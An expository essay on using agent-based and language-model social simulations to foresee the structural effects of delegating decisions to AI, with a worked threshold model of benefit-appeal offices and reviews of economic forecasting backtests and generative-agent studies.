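# Social simulation as a way to foresee the structural effects of delegating decisions to AI

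## What is a social simulation, and what would it have to foresee?

A social simulation is a computer program in which many simulated people, firms or offices interact, and which records what happens to the group. Researchers use these programs to study outcomes that no participant chooses, such as segregated neighbourhoods or swings in a financial market. The method goes back to the early 1970s, when the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of households that move away once too few of their neighbours share their race. Although his households tolerated a good deal of mixing, the simulated town could end up with almost none. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces the field from Schelling through a boom in the 1990s, when computers became widely available, and a slump after 2010, when digital data drew social scientists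 elsewhere. A revival began in 2023, when researchers started using AI language models to play the simulated people.

People and institutions are handing tasks and decisions to AI systems, usually one at a time. Each choice may be sensible for whoever makes it, but together they may still change how an economy or a state works. Whether a simulation can give useful warning of such a change depends a lot on exactly what it has to foresee.

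### One office among 10,000

In a hypothetical country, 10,000 public offices decide benefit appeals. Someone who is refused a disability or housing benefit can write to the local office, where a caseworker reads the file and upholds or reverses the refusal. Most appeals are routine, and one short-staffed office asks an AI assistant to take those over.

With that request, the office delegates to an AI system a decision that a person used to make. From inside the office, the change looks good, because claimants hear back in days and caseworkers have time for the hard files.

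The trouble, if there is any, lies further off. Caseworkers learn their job on routine appeals. Suppose that most offices make the same request over the next ten years. New staff no longer get the practice, the training courses close for want of pupils, and an office whose AI system fails can't borrow a caseworker from the next town, because the next town has none either. No office chose this. A change of that kind, in how a market, an institution or a society works, which arises from many choices together and which no single chooser intends, is a structural effect. (It need not be a bad one. If appeals became so quick that more people with a good case bothered to appeal, that would be a structural effect too.)

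The most important number in the example is the share of the 10,000 offices whose staff could still decide appeals without the AI. If a ministry discovers a serious error in the system, it can switch the AI off and have staff decide appeals by hand after a weekend if that share is 95%, but not if it is 5%, regardless of the legal rules on human oversight.

The share matters for more than benefit appeals if the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) holds. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed people, because firms relied on workers, who then had wages to spend, and states relied on the taxes those workers paid. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, that need goes away, even if people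 can still vote and shop. A state that draws its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens have a say. The loss then spreads, since firms that have replaced their workers can spend their wealth on influencing policy. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over their society in this way, step by step, without a sudden takeover. The argument is about incentives, and nobody has measured such a loss of influence. The paper cites figures that show how much the economy has depended on people, such as labour's steady share of about 60% of US output for over a century. These figures can't show what an economy does once it stops depending on people, and the paper grants that the dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

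### A model small enough to run by hand

The usual tool for questions like this is the agent-based model (ABM), a program in which many simulated individuals follow rules and interact, so that a researcher can observe the aggregate pattern. *Quantitative agent-based models* (Farmer, 2025) describes how to build one. The modeller picks the agents, gives each a method for making decisions, and writes software that imitates the institutions around them in as much detail as matters. At each time step the agents gather information and decide, and the computer works out the consequences, which become part of the information for the next step. Standard economic models assume that people choose the best option open to them and solve equations for the state in which all those choices fit together, but an ABM does not have to assume optimal choices or such a state.

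*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) gives a more exact definition. A model has *N* distinct agents. Each agent *i* has variables that change over time, *x*(*i*,*t*), and fixed attributes, *a*(*i*). Their environment has its own changing variables, *y*(*t*), and fixed parameters, *θ*. The model is a rule that takes all the past values of *x* and *y*, together with *a* and *θ*, and gives the probabilities of the present values. The rule does not assume that the system must reach an equilibrium.

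Sociology has a model that fits this definition and is small enough to work through by hand. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does. The riot was only an illustration, and Granovetter listed the spread of innovations among the model's other uses, so replacing the rioters with offices is a small step.

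Suppose each of 100 offices delegates its routine appeals once a given number of others have. An office might wait because the legal risk is smaller after courts have accepted other offices' AI decisions. A ministry that compares processing times also puts more pressure on the slow offices as the number of fast ones grows. In the terms of Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, *N* is 100, *x* records whether an office has delegated, *a* is its threshold, and *y* is the number of offices that have delegated. Each step is a month, in which every office looks at the previous month's count and delegates if the count has reached its threshold. An office that has delegated does not go back.

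Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one office at each number. In month 1 no office has delegated yet, so only the office with threshold 0 delegates. In month 2 the count is one, so the office with threshold 1 delegates too. One more office follows each month until month 100, when the office with threshold 99 delegates because all the others have.

If the office whose threshold was 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, and the other 99 thresholds stay the same, one office still delegates in month 1. In month 2, no other office is willing to delegate when only one has done so. Two offices are each waiting for two others to delegate, and neither will go first, so the process stops with one office delegating.

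| End of month | Offices that have delegated, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Offices that have delegated, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

The average threshold is 49.5 in one population and 49.51 in the other, so a survey of how willing the offices are to use AI would find no difference between the two. Yet an observer who saw only the result would describe one population as enthusiastic about AI and the other as sceptical, except for a single office. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does.

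Let *r*(*t*) be the proportion of offices that have delegated by month *t*, and *F*(*x*) the proportion whose threshold is at most *x*. Then *r*(*t*+1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for a complete cascade: for every count *L* from 0 to 99, more than *L* offices must have a threshold of *L* or less. The altered population fails at *L* = 1, because only one office has a threshold of 1 or less. If the office with threshold 50 had moved to 51 instead, delegation would stop at 50 offices.

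So far the model counts delegations, but the number of interest was the share of offices that can still do without the AI. Calculating it takes one more rule. Purely for illustration, the rule here is that an office loses its ability to decide appeals 24 months after it delegates, as the experienced staff leave. With the unbroken row of thresholds, 60 offices have delegated after five years, 36 of them at least 24 months ago, so the share is 64%. With the gap, it is 99%. In the unbroken row, 24 offices have delegated after two years but the share is still 100%, so a ministry that watched only the share would have seen no change.

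A modeller also has to decide the order in which agents act. Farmer distinguishes models in which agents all decide at once, without knowing each other's choices, from models in which they take turns and see each choice as it is made. If the offices with thresholds 0 to 99 take turns within a month, in order of threshold, all 100 delegate in the first month, reaching the same end point as before a hundred times faster. The order can't change the end point in this model because no office ever takes its appeals back, but it can in models where agents reverse their decisions.

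The last ingredient is repetition. Real groups don't have exactly one member at each threshold, so Granovetter considered groups of 100 drawn at random from a large population in which all thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common. The chance that a group contains nobody with threshold 0 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%, and then nothing starts. Another 14% of groups have one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1, so the process stops at one. If the 10,000 offices were divided into 100 districts and each office watched only its own district, about 51 districts would end with one delegating office or none, while others would go much further. The districts all draw on the same population, so they differ only by luck. A single run of a model with random elements likewise shows only one possible outcome, so modellers run it many times with fresh random draws and report how the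 results spread.

Most of this can be calculated with an equation, but a program becomes necessary when some offices influence each other more than others do. Granovetter modelled unequal influence by letting people count a friend's behaviour double. A person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 others rioting would normally stay out. If 15 of the 48 are among that person's 20 friends, the perceived proportion is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Offices that take more notice of their own county than of the rest of the country would behave the same way. Granovetter and his co-workers tried repeatedly to derive the results for such networks algebraically, failed, and simulated them. Thresholds of 0 to 99 produce a complete cascade when everyone has equal influence, but with almost any pattern of friendships the most common result was a single rioter.

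No real office has a threshold as exact as these. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the strict rule with a probability. An office with threshold *T* delegates with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))) when *L* percent have delegated, and *m* sets how strictly offices stick to their thresholds. At *m* = 0.2, the stricter of the two settings they mainly used, an office with threshold 2 that sees one delegation has a 45% chance of delegating that month, while an office with threshold 50 has a chance of about one in 18,000. The gap at threshold 1 therefore no longer holds up the spread of delegation for long. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of individual randomness removed most of the group's unpredictability, which is the opposite of what one would expect. They also allowed agents to drop out again, which is doubtful for the appeals offices because an office that has lost its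 caseworkers can't easily take the work back. Still, their result is a good reason not to read the one-office-or-a-hundred contrast as a description of any real administration.

### When a language model makes the choice

In these models, an agent decides by comparing two numbers that the modeller wrote down. In a language-model simulation, some or all agents' decisions are made by a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. The modeller gives it a persona, a description of the person it is to act as, for example the head of a rural benefits office with eleven staff and a four-month backlog, who has heard that 34 other offices have delegated. The model replies, and the program turns the reply into a move. Many such agents also have a memory of earlier events and a way to make plans. Everything else stays the same, including the time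 steps, the order of moves and the aggregate count. Nobody has to invent thresholds, and agents can respond to a reason, a rumour or a badly worded circular. Larooij and Törnberg list the drawbacks. Nobody can say why the model answered as it did, and the same question can bring a different answer the next time. Its portraits of social groups tend toward stereotype. Its training text may also include accounts of the events it is supposed to simulate, in which case it can repeat history without producing anything from the interaction. A persona has no number that a modeller can change to test an assumption, as they could by raising a threshold from 2 to 3.

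### Illustration, explanation and two kinds of forecast

A simulation built for one purpose may be useless for another. The example of the 100 offices is meant to show what is possible. It proves, without any data about offices, that two nearly identical populations can end up far apart.

Explaining a pattern requires more. Farmer describes a simulated market with two traders, a bank that borrows more when prices have recently been calm and a fund that buys when the price looks low. Prices climb slowly for years and then crash, even without outside shocks. If the bank measures calm over the past two years, the industry standard, the cycle lasts about ten years, roughly as long as the smooth growth before the 2008 crisis. The mechanism can therefore produce such a cycle, but it may not have produced the real one, because, as Larooij and Törnberg point out, several different individual mechanisms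 can lead to the same large-scale pattern. Similarly, if only a third of the appeals offices could work without AI in 2035, the cause could be offices copying each other or a budget cut that hit all of them at once.

Forecasts can also be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen if things continue as they are, for example that 70% of offices will be able to work without AI in 2030. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) gives the example of pundits who announce that growth will be slow next quarter and pick up by the fourth, without adding that a messy war in Iraq might change that. Judging a delegation requires a conditional forecast, which predicts how the outcome will differ if a stated action is taken rather than not. An example is a forecast of how much lower the share of offices that can work without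 AI will be if the assistant accepts this office's request than if it declines.

A method can forecast the future well without being able to predict what difference an action would make, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the share has dropped by three points a year for a decade. Extending that trend may forecast 2030 very well, but it can't predict what happens if an office refuses, because the trend line doesn't represent individual offices. A model that misses a recession, and so gets the 2030 level wrong, might still be right about the effect of an action if the recession would have happened with or without it.

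Macroeconomists use the term "conditional forecast" more loosely. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) uses it for any projection that takes the future path of some variables as given, whatever moved them. It treats scenario analysis, which also specifies the shocks behind the path, separately. A statistician could assume that 3,000 offices delegate by 2028 and project the share of capable offices from past data. But if offices delegate mostly when the ministry cuts their budget, and the cuts also drive caseworkers out, the projection could be accurate and still mislead an office with its budget intact that wants to know what its own delegation would do.

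According to *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), a paper on simulated online communities, the stricter sense requires pairs of runs that start from the same state, one with the intervention and one without, repeated often enough to estimate how likely the outcome is in each. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) shows how modellers can check part of this. It uses a single model of behaviour and hospital admissions throughout and changes only the future policy the model receives. For real-time forecasts, the researchers carried the current policy forward because nobody knew what governments would do next. To validate the model, they supplied the policies that governments went on to adopt and withheld the later hospital admissions. They then put in policies that nobody had adopted. The validation covers only the policies that governments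 adopted, because there are no admissions to compare with for the others.

### Accurate enough for what?

Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, sets out engineers' criteria for when to believe a simulation, which social simulators have since adopted. A model has operational validity if its output is accurate enough for its purpose over the whole range of cases it is meant to cover. Sargent concludes that a model that has to answer several questions needs a separate test for each, and that modellers should decide how much accuracy they require before they start to build, or very early on. A model may also be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, so passing many tests doesn't guarantee that it is valid over the rest of its range.

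How accurate a model of the appeals offices must be depends heavily on its purpose. A ministry planning its training budget wants to know the share of capable offices in five years, and an error of two percentage points would hardly matter. The assistant's question concerns one office in 10,000. If that office loses its ability to decide appeals and no other office reacts, the share falls by 0.01 percentage points, two hundred times less than the error the ministry can tolerate. Any larger effect has to come through the other offices, so it depends on who watches whom and where the gaps in the thresholds lie, the same details that changed the small model's result from 100 offices to one. An error that both runs share, such as a wrong guess about retirement ages, may largely cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, but a model that is accurate enough for the ministry may still be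 too inaccurate for the assistant's question.

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) recommends testing the comparison itself by checking whether a deliberate change to the mechanism moves the aggregate in a consistent direction, and whether the conclusion survives a new random seed or a rephrased prompt. Without such tests, the paper recommends reading the output only as what follows from the assumed mechanisms. The 64% above, for example, follows from the thresholds and the 24 months, both of which were invented.

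Sargent also points out that a theory about a system that doesn't exist yet can't be validated, because there is nothing to run experiments on. Sargent's examples include changes to an existing system. A country where nearly all offices have delegated their appeals to AI is a system that doesn't exist yet. A modeller can still check the parts that do exist, such as how offices have responded to each other's choices, and look at how well models of the same type have matched economies that kept statistics.

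## How well do agent-based models forecast economies?

National economies are a good place to check simulations against real outcomes, because statistical offices count the people and firms in them and publish new figures every quarter. A modeller can start a simulated economy from the figures for the end of 2012, run it forward, and compare it with the real economy from 2013 to 2015. This is called a backtest, because it tests the model on past data that the modeller didn't use to fit it. Economists had been building agent-based models for decades before they tried this on a whole country.

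### From invented economies to a real one

As Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) recount in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, the first agent-based model (ABM) dates from the 1930s, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly worked one out by hand to study how neutrons travel. The economist Guy Orcutt built the first economic one in 1957. Simulated stock markets followed in the 1990s, but economists used the method much less than ecologists or military planners did. Whole-economy models caught on only after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which the standard models had failed to predict. The European Commission funded some of the largest, and a 2018 survey sorted macroeconomic ABMs into seven main families.

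Most of these models represented no particular country. The number of agents was often arbitrary, and it could be unclear whether one step stood for a month or a year, so such models couldn't forecast a given country's GDP for a given quarter. Their builders checked them against "stylised facts", patterns that turn up in most economies, such as irregular booms and slumps or a handful of huge firms among thousands of tiny ones. Passing that check proves little, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can produce almost any pattern.

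### One simulated quarter in Austria

Poledna and colleagues built a model that could forecast Austria's economy, with an agent for every person in the country. In the version that starts at the end of 2010, 4.7 million agents have a job, are looking for one, or own a firm. The other 4.1 million are children, students, pensioners and others outside the labour market. The firms belong to 62 industries, with as many firms in each as the business statistics show. A government collects taxes and pays benefits, and some 150,000 public bodies such as schools and municipalities buy goods. The model also includes one commercial bank, a central bank, and foreign buyers and sellers.

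Nearly all the starting figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Its input–output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry, which determines how much steel or electricity a simulated carmaker needs for each unit of output. Where the statistics give only totals, the researchers calculated average rates. For example, they divided Austria's income tax revenue by its taxable income to get 21%, and every simulated taxpayer pays that rate, although real Austrian rates rise with income. Unemployment benefit is set at the legal rate of 55% of net pay. At the start of a run, the model exactly reproduces that quarter's GDP and the size of each industry.

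Each step of the simulation is one quarter. It begins with a forecast of growth and inflation, which all agents share. The forecast comes from an autoregressive model of order one, or AR(1), a formula that predicts the next value of a series from its latest value alone:

next value = *β* + *α* × latest value + random error

The program re-estimates *α* and *β* every quarter as new simulated figures come in. It also draws random shocks to the forecasts, exports, imports and government spending. A firm then plans to produce what customers wanted last quarter, plus the expected growth. If it is short of cash, it asks the bank for a loan, and if it is short of staff, it advertises jobs, which unemployed agents fill in random order. It then produces as much of the plan as its staff, materials and machines allow. A bakery that sold 100 loaves and expects growth of 1% plans 101, but it bakes 98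 if it finds only enough bakers for that many.

Buyers then visit firms at random, with better odds for large firms and those with low prices. Some firms end the quarter with unsold stock, and some buyers may find that firms have sold out. Finally, the program updates each agent's accounts, including deposits and debts. A firm with neither cash nor equity left goes bankrupt, and a new one replaces it. The bank writes off part of the old firm's debt and may then have less to lend to others, and the people who lost their wages spend less next quarter. Trouble can spread through the economy this way without any outside shock. GDP is the sum of everything the agents produced, minus the materials they used up. Each forecast is the average of 500 runs of the model, covering up to twelve quarters.

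### A tie with a two-parameter formula

The backtest had 39 starting dates, from the first quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2019, and scored forecasts up to the end of 2019. It used the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives large errors extra weight.

Poledna and colleagues compared the ABM with four other models. The first was the same kind of AR(1) formula that the agents use. The second, a vector autoregression (VAR), predicts several series together, each from the recent values of all of them. The third, a vector error correction model (VECM), is a VAR that also assumes that some of the series, such as exports and GDP, keep to a stable long-run relation. The fourth was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the standard tool of central banks. It bases its forecasts on the assumption that households and firms make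 the best possible plans and correctly understand how the economy works, though they cannot foresee random shocks.

The GDP errors in the table are roughly percentages. The errors for the VECM, the DSGE model and the ABM were calculated from the percentage differences that Poledna and colleagues report.

| Quarters ahead | AR(1) | VAR | VECM | DSGE | ABM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
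| 4 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

Three years ahead, the ABM's error was about half the VAR's, but the AR(1), a formula with two parameters, did just as well as the ABM. The VAR was a weak benchmark at that horizon, and the VECM had the lowest error at every horizon. For GDP, Poledna and colleagues found no significant difference between the ABM and either the VAR or the AR(1) at any horizon. The test period holds only three three-year stretches that don't overlap, so even a real difference would have been hard to detect.

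In 25 comparisons, covering five series at five horizons, the ABM was significantly better than the AR(1) only once, by 1.5% on inflation a year ahead. Chance alone would produce about one such result. On household consumption, the ABM was 16% worse than the AR(1) one quarter ahead but 20% better three years ahead, and on investment it was slightly worse at every horizon. It clearly outperformed the DSGE model on interest rates, where the DSGE model's errors were two and a half to three times those of the AR(1).

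The ABM can also break its forecast down by industry, which an AR(1) on total GDP can't do. Its errors for construction were 8% to 24% lower than a VAR's, but its error for real estate after three years was almost four times the VAR's. Poledna and colleagues attribute the real estate error to the way national accounts estimate the rent that homeowners would pay to live in their own homes, which no agent in the model decides.

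The researchers also tested the models after giving them the actual course of Austria's exports, imports and government spending. This is a conditional forecast only in the looser sense that macroeconomists use. The AR(1)'s error at three years fell from 2.89 to 1.44, and the ABM's error was 12% lower than that, again not a significant difference. Having this information improved the forecast far more than replacing the AR(1) with a model of nearly nine million agents.

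All of these scores are worth discounting a little, because nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The researchers used final, revised statistics, and Austria's input–output tables appear four to five years late. They acknowledge this and describe the exercise as a check on how well the model fits Austria. They claim only that the ABM can compete with its rivals, and the results support that.

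### Letting the data choose the parameters

Nearly every number in the Austrian model comes directly from a statistic or a law, so there was little to tune. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa, Farmer and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was making the forecasts less accurate. Their model has a housing market, people grouped into households, and a more detailed credit market. Each agent represents 1,000 real ones, and there are 18 industries. They ran the model separately for each of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and treated the rest of the world as a single trading partner.

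They also left seven parameters open. Some of them set how far a firm cuts its production plan to fit the staff, materials and machines it already has. At 0, the firm ignores the shortage when it plans, and at 1, it plans only what it can make. No statistical office collects such a number, so the researchers had to infer it by calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits observed data.

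They estimated the model's parameters with a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values and uses data to narrow it. Such methods normally need a formula for how probable the observed data are under each parameter value, but nobody can write one down for a model with so many interacting agents. Instead, the researchers ran the simulation many times with parameter values drawn at random from the starting range, and recorded the average growth rates from each run. They then trained a neural network to work backwards from the growth rates to the parameter values that probably produced them. Given the real average growth of GDP, prices, household consumption, government consumption and investment from 1990 to early 2013, the network returned a probability distribution over the parameters. For each forecast, they drew values from that distribution and ran the model 1,000 times.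 A second neural method, which estimates a ratio of probabilities, gave similar results.

Three of the seven parameters were on/off switches that determined whether a firm considered its own growth prospects, demand and costs in addition to the shared forecasts. The researchers tried all eight combinations, and in all 38 countries the forecasts were best with all three switched off.

Wiese and colleagues tested forecasts from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017. The table shows how much lower each model's typical error was than an AR(1)'s, with a minus sign where it was higher. The new model's results are from the first neural method.

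| Series | Poledna model: 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years | Wiese model: 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | −3% | −9% | −10% | 41% | 43% | 62% |
| Inflation | −2% | 2% | 2% | 44% | 50% | 63% |
| Household consumption | −12% | −19% | −22% | 60% | 38% | 44% |
| Government consumption | 1% | −1% | 0% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Investment | 30% | 28% | 31% | 62% | 57% | 58% |

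The new model's error in forecasting GDP three years ahead was about 65% lower than the Poledna model's. The new model was also more accurate on every series in 33 of the 38 countries.

These margins are much larger than anything in the Austrian test, and part of the reason may be that the two teams measured error differently. Poledna and colleagues averaged 500 runs and then measured how far the average missed. Wiese and colleagues measured how far each run missed and took the median. A single run misses partly because the model is wrong and partly because the run contains random shocks. Suppose a model's average forecast is off by 0.6 and the shocks in a typical run add an unrelated error of 0.8. A typical run is then off by 1.0, because the squares of unrelated errors add. A model with the same average forecast and no shocks would be off by 0.6, so it would score 40% better without forecasting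 any better. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the real margin comes from smaller shocks.

Wiese and colleagues chose the seven parameters that seemed to improve forecasting performance the most. It is unclear from the main text whether they judged this on the years from 2013 onwards. If they did, the backtest was not entirely on withheld data.

Wiese and colleagues also compared the two ABMs using Bayes factors, which don't depend on the error score. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave to the observed data before any fitting, and it penalises a model for having more parameters to adjust. About 65% of the 760 Bayes factors, one for each country and starting date, favoured the new model. About a third therefore favoured the old one, which is a lot for a model that did so much worse in the table. Wiese and colleagues say the test was harsh on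 their model because it gave equal weight to all parameter values in the starting range, including poor ones. Overall, the evidence suggests that calibration improved the forecasts, but probably by less than the headline figures indicate.

### Ninety agents or nine million

In *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025) tested whether the accuracy of these models comes from their detail. They rebuilt the Poledna model for Austria and ran it at six sizes, from one agent per 100,000 real ones up to one for one. At the smallest size, Austria's population scales down to about 90 people.

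The model's size made little difference to its GDP forecasts. One quarter ahead, the smallest version's error was 9.0% lower than the AR(1)'s, and the full-size version's was 7.8% lower. Three years ahead, their errors were 4.9% and 2.9% higher than the AR(1)'s. None of these differences from the AR(1) was statistically significant.

Di Domenico and colleagues attribute this to how similar the agents are. All firms in an industry have the same production technology, all households spend the same share of their income, and everyone uses the same forecast. Buyers can search the whole country without spending time or travelling, so few shortages arise. When agents differ so little, 90 of them behave on average like nine million. The researchers conclude that the model works mainly as a statistical model of the whole economy, and that the detailed data add little to the results.

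This matters for delegation, since in the threshold model a single office could decide the outcome because the offices watched each other. If a model forecasts GDP equally well with 90 agents, its accuracy doesn't come from interactions of that kind, so its forecasting record isn't evidence that it would represent them correctly.

The same researchers adapted the model to Italy, where the economy had a rougher decade. The model forecast Italian GDP worse than the AR(1) and the VAR up to a year ahead, and slightly better than them beyond that. It missed the debt crisis of 2011–2013. Whatever the starting quarter, the runs soon settled on much the same average growth, so a forecast made in a slump looked like one made in a boom. Di Domenico and colleagues suspect that the cause is the shared forecasting formula, which changes slowly because it draws on data going back to 1996.

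They then changed the agents' rules one at a time. When agents forecast growth rates instead of levels, the error for GDP one quarter ahead fell by 28.7%, but the forecasts for two and three years ahead got worse. When firms planned to produce what customers had wanted last quarter, or followed the recent trend in demand, overall accuracy barely changed. That is reassuring for anyone who only wants the GDP figure, but it also means that one can't tell from a good GDP forecast which of these rules real firms follow. Larooij and Törnberg raised this problem, which is known as equifinality.

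### What central banks have tried

Central banks have the staff and data for such models, and some have built them. The Bank of Canada extended the Poledna model into CANVAS (Canadian Behavioral Agent-Based Model) and tested it as a forecasting tool. CANVAS lets each firm set its growth plans and prices partly from its own demand and costs. Wiese and colleagues switched off these features for every country, including Canada, because forecasts were better without them.

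A 2016 Bank of England staff paper used an ABM of the UK housing market to study macroprudential policy, the rules meant to keep the financial system as a whole stable, such as limits on risky mortgages. Researchers later extended that work, and Wiese and colleagues took much of their model's housing market from it. ABMs are better suited to studying mortgage limits than to forecasting GDP, because a limit affects some buyers and not others, and each purchase that falls through can affect the next seller. Both banks' work appeared as staff research, which shows that central banks are interested in the method but not that either bank has used it to set policy.

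### Too many choices, too little data

Many economists have been unconvinced by ABMs, and their main complaint predates the models discussed here. In 1980 Christopher Sims warned of a "wilderness of bounded rationality". If people always choose what is best for them, a modeller who knows their aims and options can work out what they will do. Without that assumption, there are countless ways for people to choose imperfectly and no obvious way to pick among them. Critics say that an ABM with enough free parameters can fit any history, so fitting one does not explain it. They add that most ABMs were only loosely connected to data, because modellers were expected only to match a few stylised facts.

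Poledna and colleagues limited the choices they had to make. They took the parameters from public statistics and gave all agents the same simple forecasting rule. The agents keep adjusting that rule to what they observe, so the modelers don't have to choose its values. They then ran a test the model could have failed. Wiese and colleagues used free parameters, but estimated them from data up to 2013 and used Bayes factors to penalize the added flexibility.

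The answer on data is convincing for quantities such as the number of bakeries, the steel in a car and the average tax rate. These are measured facts, and a model that starts from them is tied to one country at one date. Eurostat records what a firm bought last year, but not how the firm decides what to produce next year. The modeller still picks that rule, and the Italian and Austrian experiments show that several quite different rules can pass the same test. The backtests have made it much harder to dismiss ABMs as curve-fitting, but they have done less to show that the agents behave like people.

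### What the models hold fixed

All these backtests stop at three years. They cover GDP, its main components, inflation and interest rates, and the forecasts are unconditional except in the runs that took actual trade figures as given. Conditions in these economies mostly stayed the same. Poledna and colleagues could hold the unemployment benefit rules and bank regulations constant because Austria didn't change them during the period. The last of the three-year forecasts by Wiese and colleagues run into 2020, but their score uses medians, so a few extraordinary quarters have little effect on it. When Poledna and colleagues applied their model to Austria's 2020 lockdown, they had to enter the closures and the fall in trade themselves, so that exercise didn't test unconditional forecasting.

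Di Domenico and colleagues ran the model for fifty years to see what drives it, not to make a forecast. Population and productivity stay at their starting levels, and growth follows trends in government spending, exports and imports that the researchers estimated beforehand. If firms replaced their staff with AI, or a benefits service gradually lost the ability to decide appeals, quantities that the model holds constant would change.

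## Do simulations built on language models match real populations?

In the economic models, the modeller had to choose the rules by which firms and households decide, and several quite different rules passed the same tests. A language model seems to remove that choice, because the modeller can describe a person and ask what they would do next. Researchers have compared the replies with real data at several scales, from one person's survey answers to a country's monthly statistics.

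### Twenty-five agents in a small town

Many of these simulations borrow from the design in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game The Sims, with houses, a café, a school and a park, and put 25 agents in it. A version of the model behind ChatGPT, gpt3.5-turbo, decided what each agent did. The model itself remembers nothing from one request to the next, so the researchers wrote a program that stores what happens to each agent and chooses which parts to give the model each time.

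An agent starts with a one-paragraph persona. For example, John Lin runs a pharmacy, his wife teaches at a college, his son studies music theory, and he likes his neighbour Sam Moore. The program stores each phrase as a memory, then adds a dated sentence for everything the agent does or notices, including details such as an empty refrigerator. The researchers call this list the memory stream.

The stream soon grows too long for the model to read, and a summary of all of it led to bland answers. So the program gives each memory a score and passes on only the top ones:

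score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last used the memory, reaching 89% of its starting value after a day and 43% after a week. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. To measure relevance, the program converts the memory and the present situation into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them. In a conversation about love, a week-old memory of a break-up can therefore outrank a memory of this morning's breakfast.

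With memories alone, the agents were poor at drawing conclusions. When a user asked the agent Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, it picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus often passed but hardly knew. The researchers therefore added a step called reflection, which ran whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, about two or three times a day. The program gave the language model the agent's latest 100 memories and prompted it for three questions they could answer. It then looked up memories for each question, prompted the model for conclusions, and stored those as new memories. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. With that in memory, the agent chose Maria, who is keen on her own research.

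The remaining part is planning, in which the model writes a rough plan for the agent's day, breaks it into smaller actions, and revises it when something happens, such as breakfast burning on the stove.

In the best-known result, the researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave another, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus. Over the next two game days, without further scripting, the agents passed on invitations, Maria asked Klaus to come with her, and five agents turned up at the café at the right time.

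The researchers tested the design by interviewing the agents, then interviewing them again with memory, reflection or planning removed. Each removal made the answers less believable. The most common mistakes were failing to retrieve the right memory, embellishing memories, and talking too formally. The researchers aimed only for believability, comparing their agents to animated Disney characters, and did not claim that Smallville behaves like any real town.

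Later modellers have often kept believability as the standard while making larger claims. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the field, starting from earlier surveys and a March 2025 database search that returned 35 results. They classify each test by whether it compares the simulation with something outside it and whether it relies on judgement or measurement. Asking people whether a dialogue looks human is an external test based on judgement, while checking how much the output changes when a setting changes is an internal test based on measurement. Many of the studies relied solely on judgements of believability, and in the reviewers' view even the most rigorous ones failed to show operational validity. Believability is an especially weak test for these agents because developers train language models to produce plausible text, so the dialogue in a simulated town would read well even if the town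 as a whole did not behave like a real one.

### From a village to a million agents

The simulations have grown quickly since then. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) describes a move from hand-built villages to social networks and whole economies, with one platform, OASIS, running up to a million agents. Other teams tied their agents to real data. AgentSociety placed 10,000 agents in a realistic model of a city's infrastructure, and the first SocioVerse matched its population to census totals. In some of the latest systems, AI agents also set up the simulation and write the report. The uses have become more ambitious too. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) mentions a test of universal basic income on more than 10,000 agents and simulations of diplomatic positions on international events.

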